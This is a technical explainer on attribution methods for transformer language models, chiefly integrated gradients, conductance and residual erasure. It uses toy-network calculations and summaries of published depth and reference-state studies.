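$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \, \frac{dy}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\bigg|_{k} \left(y_k - y_{k-1}\right)$$

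where $y_k$ is the unit's value at the *k*-th point on the path. The approximation costs about as much as ordinary IG. Dhamdhere and colleagues had used the longer form, which scaled so badly that they limited one of their experiments to 100 images.

Conductance is also a path method on the hidden state, but it uses a different path from layer IG. In conductance, the inputs move in a straight line, and the hidden states follow the curve the network produces from them. If both methods start from the same hidden state, they give the same total but can split it differently. Shrikumar and colleagues call their version of conductance Neuron Integrated Gradients, which makes it easy to confuse with layer IG.

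A small example makes the difference visible. Let a single input *x* go from 0 to 1, with two hidden units $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = x^2$ and the output $y_1 y_2$. Layer IG moves both hidden units in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and gives each 1/2. Conductance follows the curve:

$$\text{Cond}^{y_1} = \int_0^1 x^2 \, dx = \frac{1}{3} \qquad \text{Cond}^{y_2} = \int_0^1 x \cdot 2x \, dx = \frac{2}{3}$$

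Under both methods, the attributions add up to the output of 1. Conductance uses only hidden states that some blend of the two inputs produces, whereas layer IG's straight line can pass through states that no input produces. Conductance also needs only one reference, at the input, so its totals are equal at every layer. Like layer IG, it can't rank layers.

Early experiments give little reason to expect the integral to predict the effect of removing units better than a single gradient. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time from an image classifier. The effects correlated at 0.79 with conductance and at 0.92 with gradient times activation. They caution that removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient, which favours gradient times activation.

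Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of the units in a layer of a digit classifier to their reference values. In the second layer, the sum of the units' conductances differed from the actual change by 256 on average, and gradient times the difference from the reference differed by 255. Using 100 steps instead of 10 made no difference. They too warn against generalising, because gradients at a single point can fail badly where the output flattens out. Both groups explained scores from before the softmax, which removes one cause of flattening.

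Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, applied conductance to GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B to measure how much next-word predictions depend on a word's position, regardless of the word. They slid a ten-word window over eight texts, so that each word they counted appeared once at every position. They computed the scores with the Captum library, using an embedding of zeros as the reference. Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation describes the result as one number for each unit in the layer's output. They then added up the units' scores at each position and rescaled the totals to sum to 1 within each layer.

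In the early layers, the last two words of the window received 30% to 40% of the total attribution. Their share grew with depth in all four models, until the last word received nearly all the attribution. The profiles hardly changed between texts, or even when the words were in random order, with correlations above 0.99.

Rahimi and colleagues misleadingly describe this as a recency bias that increases with depth. The scores belong to the states at those positions, and by the upper layers the last state contains material that attention has collected from earlier words. In the toy network, B's share goes from 0 to 100% at layer 1, yet the whole output comes from the 3 that A started with. The architecture also guarantees that the credit ends up at the last position, since no attention follows the final layer. The informative part is how gradually the credit moves there. Scrambled text gives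 the same profiles, which suggests that much of this movement doesn't depend on what the words mean.

### What a layer itself adds

To ask how much layer *l* matters, one can integrate over its contribution, $c_l = a_l + m_l$, and leave everything accumulated below it in place. The path starts at $z_{l-1}$, the state without the contribution, and ends at $z_l = z_{l-1} + c_l$:

$$\sum_{t,j} (c_l)_{t,j} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G_l(z_{l-1} + \alpha c_l)}{\partial u_{t,j}} \, d\alpha = G_l(z_l) - G_l(z_{l-1})$$

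The right-hand side is the ordinary output minus the output with layer *l* skipped. This total differs between layers, so it can be used to rank them. But skipping each layer gives the same total without gradients, so the integral is useful only for dividing that total among positions or components.

In the toy network, layer 1 gets 9, because skipping it leaves B at 0 and the output at 0. Layer 2 gets 6, because skipping it leaves an output of 3. The two add up to 15, more than the output of 9, because skipping layer 1 also leaves layer 2 with nothing to square. Nguyen's IG-Lens uses a different construction whose terms do add up across layers.

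*LIG* has a similar name but answers a different question. It applies IG from the states entering a layer to the states leaving it, and the model's final answer plays no role. IG needs a single number to explain, so the method uses the distance between the layer's output at token *j* and what that output would be at the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_j(\alpha) = \left\| z_{l,j}(\alpha) - z_{l,j}(0) \right\|_2$$

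The scores describe which tokens' incoming states account for the new state at token *j*. A token can have a large score even if the new state has no influence on the answer.

The paper's main experiment tests whether separate scores for attention and the MLP combine to give the scores for the whole layer. On 1,700 sentences, the average distance between the two sets was 0.214 when the reference for every token was the state of token *j*. With zero as the reference for the whole layer, the best combination had a distance of 0.769. According to the paper, the two distances should not be compared, because the reference changes the scale. Within each group, the reference for attention mattered much more than the one for the MLP.

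### What the depth studies computed

The two studies that pair IG with residual erasure give few details about their version of IG. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* cites the original method and adds that the gradients are for all answer tokens but not for the prompt. This restriction makes sense, because including predictions of the prompt's tokens would give every prompt position credit up to the last layer. But the paper's description of the method doesn't specify the reference state, the number of steps or how to combine the components of a state into one number on the map.

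Hu and colleagues write that the metric attributes the prediction to "contributions from each layer". They describe computing the gradients of the answer tokens' logits with respect to the activation at each layer and position, but mention no integral, reference state, step count or method of aggregation. Both papers link to public code, but their text alone is not enough to reproduce the maps.

It also does not specify whether the maps concern states or contributions. A layer adds its contribution to the stream, and addition passes gradients through unchanged, so the gradient is the same for the contribution $c_l$ and the state $z_l$. The results differ only after one multiplies the gradient by $c_l$ or $z_l$ and chooses a path.

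These choices affect whether a map fades with depth. In the toy network, the totals over both positions are as follows, with zero as the reference where the method needs one.

| Quantity | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG on the state | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient times activation | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Gradient alone | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Gradient averaged along the path | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| IG on the layer's contribution | none | 9 | 6 |

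Both papers report that the answer's dependence on the prompt or on earlier layers declines in the second half of the network. If their maps show signed IG on states, with matching references, the decline must mean that credit has moved to the positions that predict the answer.

If the maps show gradients alone, part of the decline may come from the growth of the residual stream, which *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found to be rapid in Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer normalises its input, so a change of fixed size has less effect when the stream's norm is larger. If the gradients are multiplied by contributions, the maps will also reflect the size of those contributions, which in the same model drops sharply relative to the stream around the middle and recovers only in the last few layers.

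## Residual erasure: definition and procedure

Residual erasure is easier to specify than integrated gradients because it is an experiment on the network. It needs only a replacement state and a measure of change, without gradients, a path or a rule for combining components.

The idea is older than transformers. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, explained the decisions of smaller language networks by erasing a dimension of a word vector, a hidden unit or a whole word, and measuring the effect on the correct label. Let *S* be the negative log-probability of that label and $S_{\neg d}$ its value after erasing *d*. The importance of *d* is the average over examples of

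$$\frac{S_{\neg d} - S}{S}$$

(The printed formula has the numerator the other way round, but the reported scores follow this order.)

They found that in a network that labels parts of speech, a few input dimensions had most of the importance, while higher layers spread it more evenly over their units. Zeroing any single unit in a higher layer therefore did less harm, but this doesn't mean that the model needed the higher layers less. Residual erasure replaces all components of a state at once, so spreading importance over the components at one position cannot lower its scores, though spreading it across positions still can.

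### The procedure

The procedure in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* and in the follow-up by Hu and colleagues has six steps. As before, $z_l[t]$ is the state of position *t* after layer *l*.

1. Run the model over a dataset and average the states after each layer, over all examples and positions. This gives one vector per layer, $\mu_l$. Both studies used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.
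2. Run the prompt together with its recorded answer. Store the states and, for each answer token *i*, the vector $y_i$ of probabilities over the whole vocabulary.
3. Pick a position *t* and a layer *l*, and replace $z_l[t]$ with $\mu_l$. Leave every other position as it was after layer *l*.
4. Run layers *l* + 1 to *L* and the output step, which gives new probabilities $y'_i$.
5. Record the largest change over the answer tokens:

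$$E[t, l] = \max_i \left\| y_i - y'_i \right\|_2$$

6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every position and layer.

The average is meant to stand for a token about which the model has no specific information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists other replacements that researchers use for the outputs of network components, including zero, activations from a different input, and a constant chosen to keep the model's loss low.

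The erasure leaves the states at other positions unchanged only at the layer where it is applied. In higher layers, any later position that attends to *t* may change, and those changes produce the score. Positions before *t* never change, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Erasing the second token of an answer can therefore affect the predictions of later tokens, but not of the first or second.

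The layers above *l* also run at position *t*, starting from the average state. They cannot recover the erased token's identity, because no earlier position has it, but they can still collect information from earlier positions. If a model moves the information about "France" to the position of "is" at layer 15, erasing "is" after layer 5 may have little effect, since attention at layer 15 can still retrieve that information.

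### What the number measures

Expanding the square of the distance gives its range:

$$\|y - y'\|_2^2 = \|y\|_2^2 + \|y'\|_2^2 - 2\, y \cdot y'$$

Probabilities are never negative and sum to 1, so each squared length is at most 1 and the last term never raises the total. The distance lies between 0 and √2, about 1.41. It reaches √2 only if one token has probability 1 before the erasure and a different token has probability 1 afterwards.

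A complete loss of the answer can score much less than that. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 1, and the erasure makes it spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens. The distance is then almost exactly 1. The same holds for partial losses. If "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the distance is 0.71 when a single other token, previously at zero, gains the whole difference, and close to 0.5 when thousands of tokens share it. A score of 1.4 instead of 1 therefore means that the probability moved to one other answer instead of spreading over many, not that the original answer depended more on the erased state.

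The bounded distance is not very sensitive to small changes in a confident prediction. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the distance is about 0.01. The relative measure of Li and colleagues would be about 9, because the negative log-probability grows tenfold. But their measure has no upper limit and becomes huge when the original loss is tiny. In one of their sentiment classifiers, the word "masterpiece" scored 104. The bounded distance is probably better for finding the depth at which an answer stops depending on a token, but a low value shows only that the probabilities barely changed.

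The distance also has no sign, so it is the same whether "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 or rises from 0.5 to 0.9, provided the other tokens change by matching amounts. A map of residual erasure therefore doesn't show whether a token made the correct answer more or less likely. Li and colleagues kept the sign and used it to study errors. When they deleted "revelatory", which praised one of the actors, from a negative film review, their classifier got better at recognising the review as negative.

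Taking the maximum over answer tokens also hides how many tokens an erasure affects, and which ones. If an answer has four tokens, an erasure that shifts one prediction by 0.8 and leaves the rest alone gets the same score as one that shifts all four by 0.8. Neighbouring cells of a map may get their values from different answer tokens, so a column that looks like one long dependence might be two shorter ones. Adding tokens to an answer can raise the score but never lower it, which makes maps for answers of different lengths hard to compare.

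One advantage of taking the maximum over the answer tokens is that a value near zero at some layer means the erasure there had almost no effect on any of them. Averaging could make a dependence seem to fade early when one token still has it.

### The cost

A full map takes *T* × *L* altered runs for *T* positions and *L* layers. With 60 positions, that is 1,680 runs for the 28-layer Qwen model and 3,840 for the 64-layer one. Each run can start from the stored states at the layer of the erasure, which saves slightly more than half of the computation. One run gives the changes for all answer tokens, so a longer answer requires more computation only because it adds positions.

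Integrated gradients on the states needs one forward and one backward pass per step and layer, and each pass covers all positions. With 50 steps, the 28-layer model needs 1,400 passes in each direction, however long the prompt is. The two methods therefore take about the same amount of compute for a short question, but erasing every position at every layer for a written-out solution of 2,000 tokens would take 56,000 runs.

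### The toy network

In the toy network, A starts at 3 and B at 0. Layer 1 adds A to B, and layer 2 squares B. The output is a single number, so the change in that number takes the place of the distance between probabilities. With zero as the replacement, the scores are as follows.

| | Erase A | Erase B |
|---|---|---|
| At the embedding | 9 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 9 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 9 |

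Erasing A before layer 1 leaves nothing to copy, so the output falls from 9 to 0. Erasing A after layer 1 doesn't change the output, because B already has the value and no later layer takes A as input. Erasing B at the embedding has no effect either, because B is already 0 there.

These numbers match the integrated gradients scores for the states only because one position at a time holds everything that affects the output. In general, erasure scores need not add up to the output, because each measures the effect of a separate erasure. If B starts at 1, for example, the output is (3 + 1)² = 16. Erasing A at the embedding lowers it to 1, a change of 15, and erasing B instead lowers it to 9, a change of 7. These two scores add up to 22, whereas integrated gradients gives 12 to A and 4 to B, which add up to 16. The excess of 6 is the cross term 2AB in the square. Erasing either A or B removes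 this term, so erasure counts it twice.

### How to read a score

The score at position *t* and layer *l* shows whether the layers above *l* still use information from the state at *t* that is needed for the answer. Erasing the state does not remove what later positions already collected from *t* in layers 1 to *l*. If the score at "France" is high after layer 14 and near zero after layer 15, then attention in layer 15 was the last to take anything from "France" that affected the answer. A low score can also mean that the same information was available elsewhere, or that the average state happened to work just as well.

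This reading applies only to positions that do not predict an answer token. Erasing the final state at "is" replaces the prediction of "Paris" with whatever the average final state predicts, so the column for "is" normally stays high up to the last layer. In an answer of several tokens, the same is true of every answer token except the last.

Columns can also rise with depth, as B's does in the toy network. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), which used activation patching instead of an average state, found such a handover in reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1. Patching a decisive word in the written-out reasoning had less effect in later layers. Around the layers where this effect shrank, an effect began to appear from patching the tokens just before the answer.

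A high score does not identify what the model took from the state. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows this with sentences that mention one name twice and another once, where the correct next word is the name mentioned once. Early in training, small Pythia models go through a phase in which they prefer the repeated name. The experiment replaced the state at the second mention of that name over three consecutive layers of the 160-million-parameter model. During the early phase, the correct name's lead in logits improved by 0.953 when the replacement came from a matching prompt with a different name in that position, and by 0.920 when it was a random vector of the same length. At the end of training, both replacements reduced the lead by about 4.12.

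The two replacements agreed almost perfectly, so disrupting the state was enough to produce the effect, and what replaced it hardly mattered. As the paper notes, the experiment located a state that affects the answer but didn't show which feature of that state is responsible. The experiment's signed measure also shows that the same state hurt the model early in training and helped it later. Residual erasure uses an unsigned distance, so it would have recorded only a dependence in both cases.

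### Erasing a state and removing a contribution

It is easy to confuse residual erasure with removing what a layer adds. With $c_l[t]$ for the contribution of layer *l* at position *t*, the two operations are

$$\text{erasing the state:} \quad z_l[t] \leftarrow \mu_l$$

$$\text{removing the contribution:} \quad z_l[t] \leftarrow z_l[t] - c_l[t] = z_{l-1}[t]$$

Erasure discards everything the position had accumulated up to layer *l*, including the token's own embedding, whereas removing the contribution discards only the latest addition.

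Similar names in the literature add to the confusion. In *From Semantics to Readout* (2026), "residual-delta erasure" removes a layer's contribution at chosen positions by replacing the layer's output with its input. The paper applied it to a version of Qwen2.5-Omni fine-tuned to find when a sound occurs in a recording. Removing layer 16's contributions at the audio tokens inside the model's predicted time window made the result worse for 39% of 100 test cases, compared with 13% for the same number of random audio tokens. Layer 16's contribution at those positions evidently matters, but the experiment does not test how long the model continues to depend on the states there. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "residual subspace erasure" for another operation, which removes only the part of a vector that lies in a few chosen directions.

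Layer skipping removes a layer's contribution at every position. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) writes this as replacing $h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$ with $h_{l+1} = h_l$. What the operation removes depends on the model's design. In the Qwen hybrid the paper studies, skipping a layer removes both the feed-forward block and the part that mixes positions. In the Falcon hybrid, attention and a state-space component run in parallel, and the experiment switched off only one of them, keeping the other and the feed-forward block. The paper therefore warns against comparing effect sizes between the two models.

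In the toy network, as calculated earlier, skipping layer 1 lowers the output by 9 and skipping layer 2 lowers it by 6. These reductions add up to 15, more than the full output of 9. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general reason when it explains, for its own ablations, that switching off a component removes its effect on all later layers as well as its direct effect on the logits. The 6 that layer 2 adds depends on layer 1, so both reductions include it.

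Erasing states and skipping layers are not interchangeable. A's erasure score is zero after layer 1, but skipping layer 2 would still cause a drop of 6.

### Skipping up to a cut, and local subtraction

Skipping a layer everywhere combines two effects. The layer may have prepared material that later positions use, or it may only have adjusted the prediction at its own position. To isolate the first, Hu and colleagues skip layer *s* only at positions up to a randomly chosen cut and look at the positions after it. They measure the change in the output probabilities there, and also how much each later layer's contribution changes:

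$$D(s, l) = \frac{\| c_l - c'_l \|_2}{\| c_l \|_2}$$

Here $c'_l$ is what layer *l* adds after the intervention. The value is 0 if the layer adds what it did before, and 1 if it adds nothing. It can exceed 1, like the ratio Kim and Lim measured. Hu and colleagues report the maximum over prompts and cuts, so a single unusual prompt can determine the value for a pair of layers.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) skip a layer while the model processes the prompt, then use all layers while it generates the answer. Any change in the later computation must come from the absence of that layer's output during the prompt.

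A large *D* still does not show that layer *l* uses what layer *s* wrote. Layer *s* may have changed the layers in between, which then changed layer *l*. Local subtraction separates these cases. One runs the model normally, stores all states and contributions, subtracts $c_s$ from the input of one later layer *l*, and recomputes only that layer:

$$c'_l = f_l(h_l - c_s)$$

Nothing propagates further, and the layers between *s* and *l* keep their contributions from the normal run, including whatever they derived from layer *s*. Zhang and colleagues repeat this for every pair of layers, once at all positions and once only at generated tokens.

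The two methods differ if we add a third layer to the toy network. Suppose layer 3 doubles B, so that it adds 9 to the 9 it receives. Skipping layer 1 keeps B at 0 throughout, so layer 3 adds 0 instead of 9. With local subtraction, layer 3 receives 9 − 3 = 6 and adds 6, a change of only 3, because the subtraction removes the 3 that layer 1 wrote but keeps the 6 that layer 2 made from it. For two adjacent layers the methods agree, since subtracting $c_s$ from the input of layer *s* + 1 leaves $h_s$, the same input that layer receives when layer *s* is skipped.

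## The reference state: what counts as no information

Both methods compare the actual state with a stand-in for "no information", but neither method's definition specifies what that stand-in should be. Sarpong and Commey pose the question as "Compared to what?" A black picture is a natural choice for images, but text has no equally obvious blank, so researchers have tried several stand-ins. The meaning of a score depends on which one is used.

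### The options

The simplest reference is a vector of zeros. The score then measures how the output changes when a position carries no signal. But the zero vector could lie close to the embedding of a word with a specific meaning, as Enguehard (2023) points out in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*. Zeros can also disrupt later layers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes cutting a model down to the components that one task needs. Preserving its performance took more components when zeros replaced the removed ones than when averages did.

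A padding or mask token can serve as a blank word. Padding tokens fill out short texts so that the model can process several at once, while a mask token hides a word that the model has to guess. Using either one as the reference tests how the answer changes when a word is blanked out.

Residual erasure uses the dataset average, which keeps what the states in the dataset have in common. The score therefore measures dependence on what sets this state apart from the others. A state from a random other example is at least one that the model produces, but it carries information about another text. For integrated gradients (IG), a method called Expected Gradients averages the attributions over many such references. *FRInGe* (2026) lists it among the attempts to make the choice of reference less arbitrary.

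Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a chosen contrasting prompt. If $x$ is "The capital of France is" and $x^\circ$ is "The capital of Italy is", one stores the states from the run on $x^\circ$, then runs the model on $x$ with one change:

$$z_l[t](x) \leftarrow z_l[t](x^\circ)$$

The layers above *l* run as usual on the result. Curth and colleagues did the reverse with their family stories, restoring an original state in the contrasting run. Patching tests whether the difference between the two prompts matters at that position and layer. Everything the prompts share stays in place, so the patched position still represents a country. The prompts usually have to match token for token except at a few positions, and for some tasks no good contrast exists.

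(Usage varies. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, apply the term "activation patching" to any replacement of an internal value, including zeros.)

Li and Janson propose choosing the replacement that does the least harm. For a component *A* of a model *M*, let $M_A(x, a)$ be the output on input *x* when *a* replaces the component's value. Optimal ablation uses the constant

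$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X \, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a), M(X)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference from the model's normal output and the average runs over inputs from the task. Gradient descent finds a good approximation, usually starting from the mean. The score then shows how well the model could have done without this component's information.

Li and Janson argue for $a^*$ by separating two effects of any replacement. It deletes information about the input, and the experimenter wants to measure the effect of that deletion. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Zeros, averages and random other states are all independent of the input, so they delete the same amount of information about it. If one of them does more harm than $a^*$, the excess must come from spoofing.

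An experiment on GPT-2 small replaced the outputs of attention heads and MLPs on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as inserting zeros, 17.7% as much as inserting random states and 33.0% as much as inserting averages. So about two thirds of the effect of inserting an average typically had nothing to do with lost information. Residual erasure replaces the whole state at one position instead of one component's output, so the proportion may differ there, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat the height of an erasure score as a direct measure of lost information.

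Optimal ablation also has limits, as Li and Janson acknowledge. Some spoofing can remain because there may be no value that is neutral for the model, and the optimised constant could activate mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task.

### What the choice does to the toy network

Suppose A starts at 1 in half of the data and at 3 in the other half, and B always starts at 0. The output is then 1 or 9. The table shows the effect of erasing A at the embedding when A starts at 3. The last column gives the average squared error over both kinds of input, which optimal ablation minimises here.

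| Replacement for A | New output | Change from 9 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9 | 41 |
| Average, 2 | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| Random example, 1 or 3 | 1 or 9 | 8 or 0 | 32 |
| Contrasting example, 1 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Optimal constant, √5 ≈ 2.24 | 5 | 4 | 16 |

The score ranges from 0 to 9, even though the network is the same in every row and its output depends entirely on A. The contrasting example has the largest average error because it always supplies the wrong value, whereas a random draw supplies the right one half the time.

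Averages also cause trouble when we compare layers. After layer 2, B is 1 or 9, so its average is 5. But if we insert the averages from an earlier layer and run the network on them, it squares 2 and gets 4.

| | Average state (A, B) | Output from that state | IG total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | (2, 2) | 4 | 5 |
| After layer 2 | (2, 5) | 5 | 4 |

The IG total falls from 5 to 4 at layer 2 only because the average of the squares differs from the square of the average. The effect of erasing B also falls from 5 after layer 1 to 4 after layer 2, although the output depends on B just as completely at both depths.

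Running the embedding average forward through the network would again keep the IG total constant, here at 5. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) mentions such a scheme, which sets the whole model's reference from the input. *LIG* does something similar within a single layer, using attention's output at the start of attention's own path as the MLP's reference.

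### States the model never meets

A common objection to averages is that the network never encounters them, so its response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. In the toy data, for example, A is never 2. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this problem for the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model whose path loops around two lobes, and warns that a mean state may never occur, especially in high dimensions. With the mean as the reference, IG also gave every variable little importance near the centre of the system, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is small there. In a language model, too, either method will give a low score to a state close to the average, however much the model relies on it.

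Average states also tend to be short, because the states being averaged point in different directions and partly cancel. RMSNorm rescales the short vector before each computation, but the layers add their contributions to the unscaled vector, so they change its direction more than they would change a normal state's.

Using a real state from another text only partly answers the objection. Li and Janson note that the values inside a network nearly determine one another, so almost any intervention creates a combination that no input would produce. For example, replacing the state at "France" with one from a sentence about bicycles, while leaving its neighbours unchanged, combines vectors that are realistic individually but not together.

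An unnatural reference state is a problem only if its strangeness affects the conclusion. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention move states away from their natural distribution. They call this harmless when the difference doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious when it activates pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs. Whether an intervention is harmless can also depend on the claim it is used to support.

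Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether one can tell these cases apart. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew exactly which interventions depended on them. On a task about the gender of pronouns, measuring the distance from the replaced state to the nearest real one did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway, so a replacement that looks realistic isn't necessarily safe.

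In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, at about 30% for one kind of intervention on a grammar task. That intervention searches for a direction that flips the answer after the experimenters have ruled out the obvious directions, so it is well suited to finding unusual pathways. Inserting an average involves no such search. But the check covers neurons one at a time and can miss unusual combinations, so these results are only mildly reassuring for residual erasure.

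For erasure, the distortion probably makes scores too high more often than too low, because a strange state can disturb later positions in ways unrelated to the missing information. A score near zero is therefore easier to trust than a high one, if the replacement really differs from the original.

The points between the reference and the actual state can also cause problems for IG. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examined them in LLaMA-3.2, with zero embeddings as the reference. For one prompt, where the model predicted "liberal", the plain gradient pointed to the word "Columbia", but IG gave most of the credit to the first few tokens. At 1% of the way along the path, almost all the gradient fell on those tokens. The researchers attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of models to direct attention to the earliest positions regardless of content. Gradients were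 also largest in this part of the path, so it dominated the integral. Normalisation probably contributes to their size, because it magnifies small changes to a very short vector.

Liu and colleagues' comparisons of IG with gradient times input are mixed, although they conclude that IG performs poorly for language models in general. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with padding and measured how much the prediction worsened. For the 3-billion-parameter LaMA on a word-prediction task, the damage was 0.77 with IG's ranking and 1.32 with gradient times input's. The two were practically equal for Qwen2.5 3B, at 1.80 and 1.81, and both were 0.51 for Gemma-3 4B. The same kind of path evidently harms IG's rankings more in some models than in others.

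### Repairs for text

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaced the straight-line path with one that stays near real words. The algorithm starts at the word being explained, picks a suitable neighbour from the vocabulary, adjusts it so that no coordinate moves away from the reference, and repeats these steps until it reaches the reference, which is the padding token. In one sentiment classifier, the average distance from the path to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. Sanyal and Ren report better explanations than ordinary IG in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

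Two years later, Enguehard repeated the comparison on the same types of model and the same datasets, but used the mask token as the reference instead of padding. Ordinary IG improved greatly and beat the discretized version on nearly every measure. In these classifiers, improving the reference helped more than improving the path. However, both papers tested explanations by removing words and measuring the effect, and such tests also need a stand-in for the removed words.

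Enguehard's own method, Sequential IG, moves one word at a time from the mask to its actual embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. It did better still in most comparisons. For BERT on short film reviews, removing the top-ranked fifth of the words lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.392 with Sequential IG, 0.345 with ordinary IG and 0.287 with the discretized version.

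When only one position changes, its IG score equals the whole change in output. Each word's Sequential IG score therefore equals the effect of masking that word, apart from numerical error and a scaling factor that all words share. This makes Sequential IG a form of erasure at the embedding, with the mask as the replacement.

### A trained blank

The mask worked well in these classifiers because BERT-type models learn by predicting masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, was trained with masks at every position, so the mask has become a learned representation of "no information at this position" and serves as the reference for IG.

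Madsen and colleagues contrast this with autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right and normally never learn such a state. Zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to these models, so the change in output partly reflects how the model extrapolates. The Llama and Qwen models in the depth studies are autoregressive. Researchers could train them to accept a blank, but Li and Janson point out that retraining generally changes the model being explained.

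The argument is convincing for the mask itself but weaker for the path, which Madsen and colleagues describe as consisting of states the model was trained on. During training, each token is either masked or present, so the model is never given an embedding that is 40% "France" and 60% mask. IG takes most of its gradients at such mixtures. Erasure with a mask avoids this problem because it uses only the endpoints.

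### An average over maths problems

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* uses its GSM8K average for both arithmetic and a two-hop question, which requires combining two facts and isn't a maths problem.

In a maths prompt, erasing a state to the average leaves much of its information in place. States in GSM8K presumably share the information that the text is a word problem and that a number will follow. If the answer depends on this shared information, erasing to the average won't reveal that dependence, and the score will be too low.

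In "The capital of France is", the same average removes "France" and may also add a little information about arithmetic. If the probability of "Paris" falls, the added information may be partly responsible, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. The sizes of the scores in the two maps are therefore not comparable. But if the score at "France" is close to zero from layer 20 upwards, then neither removing "France" nor adding the arithmetic had much effect on the answer, unless the two effects happened to cancel. The mismatch makes high scores in the lower layers harder to interpret, but is unlikely to cause low scores in the upper ones.

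### Checking several references

Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the reference together with the scores. Repeating the measurement with other references is more informative. For residual erasure, these could be the GSM8K average, an average over texts that resemble the prompt, and states from a few dozen random examples. A single random state is not enough, because in the toy network a draw of A = 3 changes nothing and would make A look irrelevant. For IG, printing the total next to each layer also helps readers see whether a drop comes from the reference.

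The comparison should focus on the feature of the map that supports the conclusion. In the toy network, the score for erasing A at the embedding varies with the replacement, but after layer 1 it is zero for every replacement. If the scores in a real model fade at about the same layer for every reference, the fading is probably a property of the model. If that layer shifts substantially between references, we can't tell from the map how deep the dependence goes.

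## What the two methods have shown in language models

If a model works through a problem in steps, with each step in higher layers than the one before, it should need the inputs to later steps through more layers. In the sum 4 + 9 + 2 + 7, a model that adds from left to right would use 4 and 9 first and could not use 7 until the last addition. On a map with positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top, the column for 4 would end low and the column for 7 high, so the tops of the columns would form a staircase. A model that collects all the numbers at once would give columns of equal height.

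In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts looked for this staircase in pretrained models and did not find it.

### The maps

IG and residual erasure maps were drawn for two prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, a basic arithmetic question and a two-hop question. With both methods, the arithmetic maps show that all tokens matter about equally up to roughly the middle of the network, and then their influence fades. The influence of numbers needed for later steps fades at the same depth as that of numbers needed for earlier ones.

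Csordás and colleagues call the picture from the two-hop maps "somewhat less clear". The upper half of the layers again shows little effect on the answer, even though the answer here has four tokens, which strengthens the gradient signal.

Llama 3.1 70B gave the same results. The three Qwen 3 models used more of their layers than the Llama models did, but their columns for later steps still ended no higher than those for earlier steps.

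These maps cover only one arithmetic question and one two-hop question in each of five models. The findings are also visual judgements. The paper doesn't report the layer at which each column ends or measure how much the columns differ in height. A staircase of two or three steps would be easy to miss in a model with 80 layers. The NeurIPS version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* adds the OLMo 2 models and lists the same main findings.

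### Skipping layers

Much of the paper's evidence comes from layer skipping, which covers more text. The main experiments used ten random GSM8K problems and Llama 3.1 70B. Csordás and colleagues first skipped one layer at a time at every position and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed them a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. But skipping a late layer affected the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one.

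When they skipped layers only for the tokens before a random cut in the text, layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on the computation after the cut, except for a few at the very top. Skipping second-half layers also changed the predicted probabilities after the cut much less than skipping first-half layers did. So the late layers matter for predicting the next token, but their output has little effect on the computation at later tokens.

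The logit lens's predictions begin to approach the model's final ones at about the depth where layers stop affecting later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the model's second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token.

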